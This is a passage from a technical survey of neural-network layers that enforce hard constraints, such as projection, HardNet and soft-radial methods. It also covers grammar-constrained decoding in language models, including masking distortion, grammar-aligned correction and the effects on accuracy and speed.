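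The generality caused little slowdown. On a sparse QP with 1,024 variables, cvxpylayers ran about five times faster than OptNet's solver, which cannot exploit zeros in the matrices. In a control example, a small convex program computed each action and kept its length at or below 1. Gradient descent through the layer lowered the average cost by roughly 40% from a starting point chosen without regard to the limit.

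The method assumes that the problem has a unique solution. Where the derivative doesn't exist, the linear system may be singular, and the package then returns a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues call a heuristic quantity. This allows training to continue, but the result may not be the derivative of any function.

### How a projection hides errors from the backbone

If the loss in the running example is half the squared distance between the layer's output and a desired output, its gradient with respect to the layer's output is that output minus the desired one. For a desired output of (0.8, 0.2), the gradient at (0.65, 0.35) is (−0.15, 0.15). Multiplying this gradient by the layer's Jacobian, ½ [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], leaves it unchanged, so the backbone receives the whole error and can correct it.

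Suppose instead that the desired output is (0.5, 0.2), which is well inside the feasible region. The gradient is now (0.15, 0.15), and the same multiplication gives (0, 0). The backbone therefore receives no signal, even though the output is wrong and a raw output of (0.5, 0.2) would make the error zero. Raising or lowering the total of the raw output slightly does not change the corrected output, because the layer still cuts the total back to 1.

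Some of this gradient loss is desirable. If the desired output were (0.9, 0.6), the gradient would be (−0.25, −0.25), which pulls the output out of the feasible set, so the layer should discard it. But because the Jacobian is linear, the layer also discards a pull in the opposite direction, into the set.

For linear constraints in general, the Jacobian of the projection is

J = I − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁺H

where the rows of H are the equations and those inequalities that hold with equality at the output. With H = (1, 1) this is the matrix from before. Each independent binding constraint removes one direction, so with n outputs and k such constraints, gradients survive in only n − k directions. At a corner of the feasible set nothing survives. Add the rule y₂ ≥ 0 to the example, and the layer sends the raw output (1.5, −0.2) to the corner (1, 0). It sends every nearby raw output there too, so the Jacobian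 is zero.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, call this gradient saturation. How much harm it does depends on the task. The backbone shares its weights across inputs, so gradients from other inputs may lower the total for this one. Once the raw output is feasible, the signal returns. An engineer could also add a soft penalty on the raw output's violation, since its gradient at (0.9, 0.6) points along (1, 1), the direction that the projection removes. There would again be a penalty weight to tune, but a bad weight could no longer make the final output infeasible.

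Linghu and colleagues use a penalty inside the layer for a different reason, which is speed. Any QP solver can compute the forward pass. For the backward pass, their method, dXPP, replaces the QP with an unconstrained problem with exact penalties. It sets the penalty weights from the multipliers the solver has already found, smooths the kinks over a width δ, and differentiates the result. The resulting linear system has one unknown per variable, whereas the KKT system also has one per multiplier. Linghu and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to the exact one as δ shrinks, provided the binding constraints are independent and have positive multipliers. In the running example, with δ = 0.01 and a penalty weight equal to the multiplier of 0.25, a gradient along (1, 1) shrinks to about 7% of its size instead of vanishing, because of the approximation error.

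### Πnet splits the feasible set in two

A solver that handles only projections can be much faster than a general one. Grontas and colleagues build their layer, Πnet, on the observation that a complicated feasible set is often the overlap of two simple ones. They add an auxiliary variable for each inequality. In the example this is s, which stands for the total, and the two sets are

- 𝒜, all triples (y₁, y₂, s) with s = y₁ + y₂;
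- 𝒦, all triples with s ≤ 1.

Projecting onto either set takes one line of arithmetic. To reach the point of the overlap that is closest to the raw output, Πnet uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which repeats three steps on a working point w:

1. Project w onto 𝒜 and call the result z.
2. Reflect w through z to get 2z − w. Move its first part, the one that corresponds to y, towards the raw output r, and then project the whole point onto 𝒦. Call the result t.
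3. Add a multiple of t − z to w.

Once z and t agree, the point lies in both sets and the algorithm has finished. Starting from w = (0.9, 0.6, 1.5), with standard settings (a scaling of ½ and a full step), the totals y₁ + y₂ in the first four rounds are 1.5, 1.167, 1.056 and 1.019. The excess over 1 falls by a factor of three each round and drops below the tolerance of 0.001 in the seventh. The layer outputs z, which always lies in 𝒜, so any equations among the rules hold at every round and only the inequalities remain slightly violated.

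The backward pass uses implicit differentiation again, but on the iteration instead of the KKT conditions. At the end, w no longer changes, so w = Φ(w, r), where Φ stands for one round. Differentiating this equation gives a linear system

(I − ∂Φ/∂w)ᵀ ξ = v

in which v is the incoming gradient, and multiplying ξ by ∂Φ/∂r gives the gradient for the backbone. Πnet never writes the matrix down. It solves the system with an iterative method that needs only products of the matrix with vectors, and each step costs about as much as one forward round. This allows much larger problems than OptNet could handle. Grontas and colleagues planned vehicle trajectories with around 9,000 variables and constraints. The gradient is approximate, though, because the program uses the last w it computed in place of the true limit.

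### HardNet and CAffNet use formulas

Min and Azizan avoid iteration altogether. Their layer, HardNet, enforces linear rules of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A, l and u may all depend on the input. It corrects the raw output r in one step:

y = r + A⁺ [max(0, l − Ar) − max(0, Ar − u)]

The bracket contains the amount by which r violates each bound, and the pseudoinverse A⁺ converts these amounts into a change in r. The formula brings the value of every violated rule exactly to its limit and leaves the other values unchanged. This requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so A can't have more rows than there are outputs.

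HardNet gives the closest feasible point when there is a single rule, but generally not when there are several, and the difference can be large. Suppose we add a rule that the first user may have at most 0.95. The raw output (0.9, 0.6) and its projection (0.65, 0.35) both satisfy this rule, so the projection stays the same. But HardNet must now leave the first user's share at 0.9 and take the whole cut from the second user, which gives (0.9, 0.1). This output is feasible, but whether it is sensible depends on the backbone learning to allow for the formula, which is one reason to keep the layer active during training.

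If an engineer also requires y₂ ≥ 0, A has three rows for two outputs and the formula no longer applies. CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, removes this limit. It goes through every subset of the rules that has no more rules than there are outputs. For each subset, it computes a candidate that meets those rules with equality, and it discards the candidate if it breaks any other rule. It then outputs the remaining candidate closest to r. With the limits of 1 on the total and 0.95 on the first user, the candidates are (0.65, 0.35), (0.95, 0.6) and (0.95, 0.05). The second exceeds the limit on the total and the third is further from r than the first, so the output is again (0.65, 0.35).

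If the feasible set isn't empty, at least one candidate is feasible. Every nonempty set of this kind has a smallest face, such as a corner or an edge that extends forever in both directions, and some subset of the rules describes that face completely. The candidate computed from that subset lies on the face, where every point is feasible. The trainable term mentioned earlier moves candidates along such faces but not off them.

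The drawback is the number of subsets, which can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m rules. Twenty rules give 210 subsets with two outputs, but more than a million with twenty outputs.

Neither formula solves the problem of lost gradients. As long as small changes in the raw output leave the corrected output on the line y₁ + y₂ = 1, they cannot change the total, so a loss gradient along (1, 1) becomes zero when backpropagated through the layer. This is true of any layer that moves infeasible points to the boundary, however it chooses the point.

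### Rays from a point inside the set

Ray-based layers start from an anchor, a fixed point in the interior of the feasible set. If the raw output is infeasible, the layer moves it in a straight line towards the anchor until it reaches the boundary. With the anchor at (0, 0), the layer sends (0.9, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4), reducing both values by the same proportion. RAYEN, a layer from 2023, works this way. According to Min and Azizan, it handles linear, quadratic and some other convex rules with a closed formula, but only if the feasible set is the same for every input. If the set changed, the layer would need a new interior point each time. Grontas and colleagues add that the preparation before training takes a lot of computation.

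RAYEN also loses gradients, since its corrected outputs lie on the boundary. Schneider and Kuhn's soft-radial projection changes that by stopping short of it. Write q(u) for the point that the ordinary ray method gives for the raw output u, and u₀ for the anchor. Their layer outputs

p(u) = u₀ + ϱ(‖u − u₀‖²) · (q(u) − u₀)

where ϱ is a smooth function that rises from a positive value towards 1 without ever reaching it. One possible choice is ϱ(t) = (1 + t)/(2 + t). The raw output (0.9, 0.6) then becomes (0.41, 0.27), and twice that raw output becomes (0.51, 0.34). Two infeasible points on the same ray no longer end up in the same place, so the backbone can tell them apart. The layer also shrinks outputs that were feasible to begin with, which projection never does.

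Schneider and Kuhn prove that p maps the whole space one-to-one onto the interior of the feasible set, and that both p and its inverse are continuous. They also prove that the Jacobian of p is invertible wherever it exists, so backpropagating through p at those points never turns a nonzero gradient into zero. They assume that the feasible set is closed and convex with a nonempty interior, and that the anchor lies strictly inside it.

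The drawback is that the layer can never output a point on the boundary, where the best solution to many problems lies. For these problems, the best achievable value is provably still the same, but the network approaches it only as its raw output grows without bound. With the ϱ above, a total of 0.99 requires a raw output of length 9.9, and increasing that length by 1 raises the total by only about 0.002. The gradient signal that projection removes entirely is still present near the boundary, but it is very weak, so an invertible Jacobian doesn't ensure a useful gradient.

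### What the theorems cover

The first guarantee is feasibility by construction: whatever the weights are, the output satisfies the rules. Its conditions differ from layer to layer.

| Layer | Rules it can enforce | What must hold | Violation left in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptNet | Linear | Feasible set not empty | Up to the solver's tolerance |
| cvxpylayers | Convex rules written in CVXPY | Unique solution | Up to the solver's tolerance |
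| Πnet | Convex sets that split into two simple ones | A strictly feasible point exists | None for equations, some for inequalities |
| HardNet | Linear, at most one two-sided rule per output | Independent rows | Rounding error |
| CAffNet | Linear, any number | Feasible set not empty | Rounding error |
| RAYEN | Several convex types, the same for all inputs | Known interior point | Rounding error |
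| Soft-radial | Convex sets with an interior | Known interior point | Rounding error for polytopes and balls |

When the rules depend on the input, the feasible set must be nonempty for every input the network will meet. HardNet largely ensures this by requiring the rows of A to be independent. Ay can then take any value, so the rules can contradict each other only if a lower bound exceeds its own upper bound. CAffNet accepts dependent rows and so lacks this protection. If the feasible set is empty, none of its candidates satisfies the rules and its formula defines no output.

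Universal approximation theorems state that, for any target function that obeys the rules and any tolerance, some setting of the weights brings the constrained network within that tolerance of the target. Satisfying the rules does not guarantee this, because a layer that always returned the same feasible point would also satisfy them. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a feasible point, so if the raw output is within 0.01 of a feasible target, the corrected output is too. Ordinary networks can get arbitrarily close to the target, so networks with the projection layer can too.

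HardNet can move an output farther from its target. With the limit of 0.95 in place, it moves (0.9, 0.6), which is 0.36 from the target (0.6, 0.4), to a point 0.42 away. Min and Azizan show that the distance grows by at most a fixed factor if the inputs come from a closed and bounded set and A varies continuously with them. This bound is enough to prove the theorem. Zhao and colleagues prove the same property for CAffNet without the condition on the rows, and Schneider and Kuhn prove a version for the soft-radial layer.

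These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. In the example with the desired output (0.5, 0.2), a network that produces the right answer exists, but the gradient at the raw output (0.9, 0.6) gives no direction toward it.

Yang and colleagues study training through projections onto a set defined by linear equations and inequalities. Such a projection has no ordinary derivative at the borderline points, so they use the formula J = I − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁺H everywhere, including at those points. Computing J requires only the list of binding constraints, not the multipliers. J belongs to a family of matrices called the HS-Jacobian. They prove that this family is a conservative mapping, a substitute for the derivative that adds up to the function's true change along any path. Software can therefore combine J with the derivatives of the other layers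 by the usual chain rule.

From this they derive a convergence theorem for Adam, the most common variant of gradient descent. With probability 1, the loss settles to a limit, and every point that the weights keep returning to is a critical point, where the generalized gradient contains zero. The theorem assumes that

- the other layers and the loss are of standard types, which include ReLU, sigmoid and cross-entropy;
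- the weights and gradients stay bounded;
- the step sizes shrink to zero, faster than 1/log t after t steps, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

The proof assumes bounded weights and doesn't cover training with a constant step size. More importantly, a critical point need not be a good solution. If a network trains on a single example with raw output (0.9, 0.6) and desired output (0.5, 0.2), the gradient is zero for every weight. The network is therefore already at a critical point, and the theorem holds even if training never moves it from there.

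Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier in which certain internal matrices had to have nonnegative entries and every row and column had to add up to 1. Their method used at most 64 gigabytes of memory, while unrolling an approximate method used up to 72 for 20 iterations and 76 for 30. Accuracy also improved slightly.

### Nonlinear rules

Nearly all of these results require a convex feasible set, because otherwise some raw outputs have more than one closest feasible point. Suppose a vehicle must stay out of a circular obstacle and the raw output lies almost at the obstacle's centre. A shift of a millimetre can move the closest feasible point to the opposite side, so the layer's output jumps, and its gradient does not capture the jump.

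Two recent methods handle nonlinear constraints by approximating them with linear ones near the current output. One of them, *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025), linearizes the equations c(x, y) = 0 at the current y, projects y onto the linearized equations with a closed-form formula, and repeats until the violation is below a chosen tolerance. It turns inequalities into equations by adding variables. If the constraints are linear in y, one step gives the exact projection.

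A nonlinear example is the rule that y must lie on the unit circle, y₁² + y₂² = 1. At (0.9, 0.6) the left side exceeds 1 by 0.17. One step reduces the excess to 0.006 and a second to about 0.00001. The method typically converges this fast near a solution, but it can behave erratically further away. From a point 0.01 from the centre of the circle, the first step lands 50 units away, and at the centre the step is undefined. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann therefore prove only local convergence. Their proof requires the rules to be smooth and independent at a nearby feasible point, and the backbone's prediction to be close enough to that point. The guarantee therefore no longer holds for all weights, and a well-trained backbone helps the layer succeed. On their benchmarks the outputs stayed within the chosen tolerance.

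Goertzen, Alim and Azizan (2026), in *HardNet++*, start from the HardNet formula. Applied repeatedly to linear approximations, it can get stuck, because it must move parallel to the limits of the satisfied rules and the feasible set may lie in another direction. They therefore damp the step:

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ v(yₖ)

Here J contains the slopes of all the rules, v contains the violations, and ε is a positive number. The damping permits some movement across the satisfied limits and shortens steps that would go beyond where the linear approximation is good. It also means that a single step no longer satisfies linear rules exactly. With ε = 0.3, the excess of 0.5 in the running example falls to 0.065, 0.0085 and 0.0011 in three successive steps, while the undamped formula would remove it in one.

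They prove that the violation measure, half the sum of squared violations, shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, and so tends to zero if a feasible point exists. The theorem requires the slopes of the rules to be bounded. The gradient of the violation measure must also change at a rate of at most some constant L, and the damping ε must exceed L/2. The measure must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which implies that its gradient can be zero only where the violation is as small as it can be. This condition excludes many nonconvex rules. Even the unit circle fails it, since the gradient is zero at the centre, where the violation is 1.

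Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on a control problem with a ten-step plan, five state variables and four controls. After 500 iterations per output, the plans for 100 new starting states had objective values that were on average 0.6% higher than those of a conventional solver, and 1.6% higher in the worst case. The largest constraint violation was 0.0041, four times the tolerance that Grontas and colleagues allow, and it occurred on a simple bound for the controls. The plans satisfied the nonlinear constraint to within a millionth.

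These are good results, but they don't test the theorem or the harder, nonconvex kind of rule. The equations for the system's motion alone make L at least 3, so the theorem requires a damping above 1.5, but the experiment used 0.3. All the rules in the problem are convex, including the nonlinear one, which is an upper limit on a quadratic function of the state, so a layer such as cvxpylayers could have enforced them too.

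## Constrained decoding in language models: the mechanism, the guarantee and its effect on accuracy

The constraint layers described so far correct a list of numbers, which can be adjusted by small amounts. Text can't be adjusted this way, because no small shift adds a missing bracket, but the probabilities a language model uses to generate text can. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special end marker. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before each pick.

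Suppose a reply must be a share, written as "0." followed by one or two digits. A finite automaton can track this rule with five states (nothing written, "0" written, "0." written, one digit after the point, two digits after the point). Each new character either moves the automaton to another state or has no move, which means the text can no longer become valid. At the start, the decoder allows tokens such as "0." and "0.65" and blocks "The". After "0.6", it allows only single digits and the end marker. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "5", 0.2 to the end marker and 0.3 to "%", the decoder sets the probability of "%" to zero (masking) and divides the other two by 0.7 so that they add up to 1 again (renormalization), giving about 0.71 and 0.29.

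A finite automaton can't keep track of arbitrarily deep nesting, because it has only finitely many states. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, allows brackets within brackets to any depth, so decoders for it often use a context-free grammar and a parser, which keeps a stack of the brackets still open. Tokens also don't line up with the units of the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written "bv" in a language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. No operator is complete yet, so the parser hasn't advanced, and a second component, the lexer, has to track which operators are still possible.

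### What the decoder guarantees

Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, describe constrained decoding for any rule on strings. They call a prefix completable if at least one continuation satisfies the rule. A monitor is a program that decides whether a prefix is completable. The decoder extends only prefixes that the monitor accepts, and it checks each finished text against the rule before returning it. They define two properties of a monitor:

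- It is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable.
- It is complete if it accepts every completable prefix.

Decoding is sound if every text it returns satisfies the rule, and complete if it can return every valid text. The final check makes decoding sound even if the monitor is unsound. An unsound monitor only wastes time by letting the model run into dead ends. An incomplete monitor does more harm because it blocks valid texts. Nagy and colleagues prove that with a complete monitor and either of the two most popular ways of sampling tokens, every valid text that ordinary decoding can produce is at least as likely under constrained decoding.

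For context-free grammars, a monitor can be both sound and complete, but this is harder to achieve for rules about meaning. Suppose a model must write a sum of odd integers with an even total and has written "1+2". The monitor must block "+" as the next character, because that would make 2 one of the integers, but it should allow "2", because 1+221 is a valid answer. For such rules, it is impossible in general to decide whether a prefix can be completed, even if checking a finished text is easy. The monitor in *ChopChop* for type safety in the programming language TypeScript is complete but not sound.

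In one run without type checks, a model declared a variable as constant and later wrote code to change it. A type-checking decoder would allow the declaration and block the change, but by then the code already written would need that change. Nagy and colleagues report that the model typically can't recover from such conflicts, and at best continues with legal but useless code such as blank space or comments.

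The guarantee covers only texts that the decoder returns. In one test, three code models with 7 to 13 billion weights had to rewrite short programs into equivalent ones, with 150 seconds per attempt. Without constraints, 26 of 150 attempts succeeded. Constraining the output with a grammar raised this to 39, and using a monitor that checks equivalence raised it to 124. Every program returned under the equivalence monitor is equivalent to the original by construction, so the other 26 attempts must have ended without a finished program. The grammar helped little partly because it was too permissive. For example, it accepted an English sentence that one model wrote to introduce its answer, because the sentence parsed as a series of function calls.

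A grammar can also be too restrictive. One of the models attempted 72 TypeScript tasks at five settings each. Its code compiled in 214 of 360 attempts without constraints, 126 with a grammar and 274 with type checks. The grammar covered only part of TypeScript, so it blocked programs that would have compiled.

### The closest distribution at each step

Let p be the model's distribution over the next token, A the set of allowed tokens and Z their total probability. Write p_A for the masked and renormalized distribution. For any distribution q that uses only allowed tokens,

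KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_A) + log(1/Z)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the right-hand side is smallest when q = p_A. Masking and renormalizing is therefore a projection that uses KL divergence in place of ordinary distance.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same identity holds for whole texts. Z is then the probability that the model writes a valid text without constraints, and the closest distribution is the model's own, conditioned on validity. A developer could sample from it by generating texts without constraints until one is valid, but this takes 1/Z attempts on average.

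Projecting the distribution at each step can give a different result from projecting the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model writes two-token texts whose first token is a with probability 0.9 or b with probability 0.1. It then picks a valid ending with probability 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b. Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged, and 90% of the outputs start with a. Without the mask, the model writes a valid text starting with a with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with b with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Conditioned on validity, therefore, only 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of texts start with a.

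| Distribution | Starts with a | Starts with b | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without constraints | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Masking at each step | 90% | 10% | 4.16 |
| Conditioning on validity | 9% | 91% | 2.31 |

Masking removes no probability at the first step, but nine times out of ten it removes 99% of the probability at the second. In general, masking divides the model's probability for a valid text by the product of the Z values along that text's path. This raises a text's probability more when the mask removes more probability along its path.

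In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) define a token's future validity as the probability that the model, generating without constraints, will produce a valid output after choosing that token. In the example, it is 0.01 for a and 0.9 for b. The correct weight for a token is its probability times its future validity, but masking leaves out the second factor. They prove that masking is exact at a given step if and only if all allowed tokens have the same future validity. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) contains the same theorem.

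The distortion can be large. Li and colleagues prompted a code model for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model gave a 57% probability to matrix_rank, which no longer exists in that version, and 19% to the correct name, linalg.matrix_rank. Under masking, the model still starts with "matrix", because some valid names begin that way. The mask then blocks "rank", and the probability of matrix_power, a function that computes something else, rises from 0.2% to 58%.

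Nie and colleagues measured the gap between masking and conditioning by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability the two methods give to any set of texts. When an 8-billion-parameter model had to write 16 balanced brackets, nested at most three deep, the distance was 0.996 out of a possible 1. This case is extreme, because without masking the model would have written a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

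Whether conditioning is also better for the user depends on why the endings fail. In the PyTorch example, the blocked token carried the meaning, so the model should have started differently. But suppose a and b are the answers "yes" and "no", and the model almost always adds a full stop after "yes", which the format forbids. Masking removes the full stop and keeps the model's answer, whereas conditioning switches the answer to "no" because the model follows the format more often with that answer.

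### Correcting the distortion

Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Practical methods therefore estimate future validity.

Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 with a method called ASAp. It starts as plain masking, with an estimated future validity of 1 for every allowed token, and lowers the estimates as it finds blocked continuations. In the two-token example, the first text probably starts with a. The decoder then finds that 99% of the endings after a are blocked and lowers its estimate for a to 0.01. The first text is not corrected, but the next one starts with a only about 8% of the time.

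AdapTrack uses the new estimate to decide whether to keep the text generated so far. If it chooses a and then finds most endings blocked, it keeps a with probability 0.083/0.9, or about 9%, and otherwise goes back and starts with b. In the PyTorch example, the correction lowers the probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the decoder keeps that start less than 1% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that the relative probabilities of the sequences explored during decoding match the model's own.

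One test of AdapTrack used 419 TensorFlow functions whose names became longer in the library's second version. With the new version installed, one model named the right function in 6% of cases without constraints, 11% with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 code files from GitHub, the gain over masking was smaller. Another model, for example, improved from 36% with masking to 49% with AdapTrack. On general programming tasks, the gain was at most about five percentage points. AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking did when the old version of TensorFlow was installed, and up to 60% more often with the new version, where it had more to undo.

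Learning the correction in advance takes less computation. Özgü and colleagues generate 1,000 texts per grammar without constraints and record which are valid. They then train a small model to predict validity from the states of the parser and lexer and the candidate token. During decoding, their method, SHIM, multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. The mask still applies, so the output remains valid even if the prediction is poor. Averaged over their grammars, SHIM came four to five times closer than masking to the conditioned distribution in KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, compared with up to 20 times for ASAp. SHIM needs some valid texts to learn from, but for a task like the balanced brackets, 1,000 unconstrained attempts would almost certainly contain none.

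ASAp's results were disappointing in both studies. SHIM came about ten times closer to the target than ASAp did, so ASAp did worse than masking on average. Li and colleagues also found ASAp slightly worse than masking on average over four datasets, using 2,000 samples per problem on most of them. ASAp did clearly better on a small problem built to show the distortion, where the only valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1. A model with no preference among these 17 strings should write 00000 one time in 17, but masking produces it half the time.

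Other methods accept part of the distortion to save time. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) tested one such method on three-letter strings with two forbidden strings. The KL divergence from the ideal distribution was 0.043 with masking, 0.016 with this method and 0.001 with ASAp. A method by Nie and colleagues looks only one token ahead, which adds less than 1% to the running time. In one bracket test, it reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.359. An exact calculation, which is feasible for such a small language, reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, looking one token ahead increased the distance.

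### Whether masking lowers accuracy

Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that format restrictions make language models worse at reasoning. Performance dropped when models had to reason inside a JSON object instead of in ordinary prose. This comparison changes the prompt and the form of the reasoning as well as the mask, so it can't show which change caused the drop. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) raises a similar problem with tests that compare free generation with a single constrained token. These tests shorten the model's output as well as restricting which tokens it can choose, so the effect of the shorter output is wrongly attributed to the mask.

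Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and the expected format the same and switched only the mask on and off. They also prove that masking can't lower accuracy under these conditions if the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Masking divides the correct answer's probability by a product of Z values, none of which exceeds 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. (A constraint can exclude the correct answer, in which case the proof no longer applies.)

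The proof takes the model's reasoning as given and covers only the final answer. It also treats a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. And it compares masking only with unconstrained decoding, which is a weak baseline. If the correct answer in the two-token example is the only valid text starting with b, masking raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.1, while conditioning would raise it to 0.91.

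Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Ten worked on the tasks, and the eleventh only extracted final answers from the others' reasoning. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the table shows five models' accuracy on it in percent. The models either reasoned inside a JSON object or reasoned in prose and then answered in JSON. The format mask enforces valid JSON, and the length mask also requires the answer to have exactly four letters.

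| Model | Inside JSON, no mask | Inside JSON, format mask | Prose first, no mask | Prose first, format mask | Prose first, format and length mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 1.8 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 35.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 60.9 | 61.6 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

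Adding the length mask to the format mask raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, from 53.6% to 71.0% for Llama3-8B with prose first. Inside JSON, the format mask alone could add more than that, such as 35.8 points for Gemma2-9B, which had scored zero without it. With prose first, the format mask added at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. The length mask gives the decoder information about the answer. One model listed the letters o, y, a, a correctly and then wrote "oya", which the length mask turned into "oyaa". Another put spaces between the letters, which an ordinary program could have removed afterwards. The 17.4 points therefore measure how much a developer gains by knowing the answer's shape in advance, which is useful but reveals little about the effect of enforcing a format.

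The table also shows the harm that Tam and colleagues described. With the format mask on, Llama3-8B scored 1.8% when it reasoned inside JSON and 53.6% when it reasoned in prose first. Without the mask, the score inside JSON was zero, so the mask doesn't cause the harm, but it does little to repair it. For the largest model the difference is only two points, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON. The evidence therefore favours letting smaller models reason freely and masking only the final answer.

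Masks on the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics problems, but it lowered one model's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues reported a much less favourable result in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (May 2026). They gave school mathematics problems to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and counted an answer only if it was correct and in valid JSON. With a JSON mask, the models scored 52%, 15% and 33%. Without any constraint on format, they solved 77%, 80% and 85% of the problems, but never in JSON. The team also built a tool that repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to the model's errors. With this tool and no mask, all three models scored between 84% and 87%.

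However, the prompts in the masked runs gave no instructions about format, so only the decoder imposed it. The model that scored 15% was Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 model of the same size on the same benchmark, with the format described in the prompt and a mask that also required a number, and it scored 87%. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the missing instructions are the most likely reason for a difference this large. Galeone and colleagues didn't test their improved prompts with a mask, so their results don't show whether the mask itself lowers accuracy.

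The theorem also requires the decoder to enforce the constraint correctly. Li and colleagues used a type checker to constrain decoding on programming tasks, taking each model's most likely output. For one model, the share of solved tasks fell from 57% to 52%. A complete checker would have left correct outputs unchanged, because it allows every token in them. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to limitations of the checker, which must have blocked some correct programs.

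### The cost in time

A mask requires extra computation for every token. Galeone and colleagues found that responses took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constraints as without them. In tests by Nagy and colleagues, type checking added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to a model that otherwise takes 81.

For grammars, much of the added time depends on the software. Many decoders check the tokens in the vocabulary against the grammar, so the time grows with vocabulary size. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) moves most of this work to a preparation step, which combines the conditions for all tokens into a single test of the parser's stack. The decoder then runs one test per step, whatever the vocabulary size. This method computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON, and the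 model generates text almost as fast as without constraints. The preparation also takes time, so the method saves time overall only if the grammar is used enough.

### Language models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at once, so there is no prefix to check. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) illustrates the problem with two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills the positions independently can write the invalid "..".

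The independence also makes an exact solution possible, because the model supplies a separate distribution for each position at each step. The algorithm works backwards through the automaton and computes, for every position and state, the total probability of all valid endings. This future validity is hard to compute for ordinary language models. The algorithm then samples a whole text with the correct weights. Processing the positions one after another more than doubled the running time, but a version that repeatedly splits the text in half and processes the halves in parallel added only 4%.

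The sampling is exact for each step but not for the whole process, because conditioning all the steps together on validity is intractable. The method also handles only finite automata, so it can't enforce general context-free grammars.

Dang and Ermon tested two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. When the first wrote calls to given functions in JSON, constrained decoding raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% with the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling, where the unconstrained model usually broke the format. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, it raised accuracy with the most likely tokens from 36% to 92%, although the automaton enforced only the layout and the given digits, not the rules of Sudoku. The unconstrained model kept to the layout and the given digits in only 38% of cases, so nearly all its well-formed answers were already right.

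On arithmetic puzzles in which the model must reach a target number, both models scored 100%, but no other score was possible because the automaton checked both the arithmetic and the target. On database queries and symbolic mathematics, the mask changed accuracy by less than one point when the model chose the most likely token at each step. The gains were thus largest where format was the main obstacle or where the constraint contained much of the solution.

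### Training a model to follow a format

The soft alternative is to train a model to follow formats. OpenAI used both methods in Structured Outputs, a feature it announced in August 2024. The company trained a model to follow JSON schemas, which specify the fields an object must have, and added constrained decoding because training alone could not guarantee compliance.

More recent figures show that training gives uneven results. All the models tested by Nguyen and colleagues had learned in training to write JSON to some extent. But when they reasoned inside JSON without a mask, on a version of the letter task with eight names, the share of outputs that a program could read ranged from 0% to 100%. Larger models did not always do better. Two models with 4 and 8 billion weights reached 100%, while one with 27 billion reached 82%. Some failures were trivial, such as a correct JSON object wrapped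 in formatting marks for display as code. Galeone and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrapped its answers this way every time under a simple prompt, so it scored zero even though almost 96% of its answers were right.

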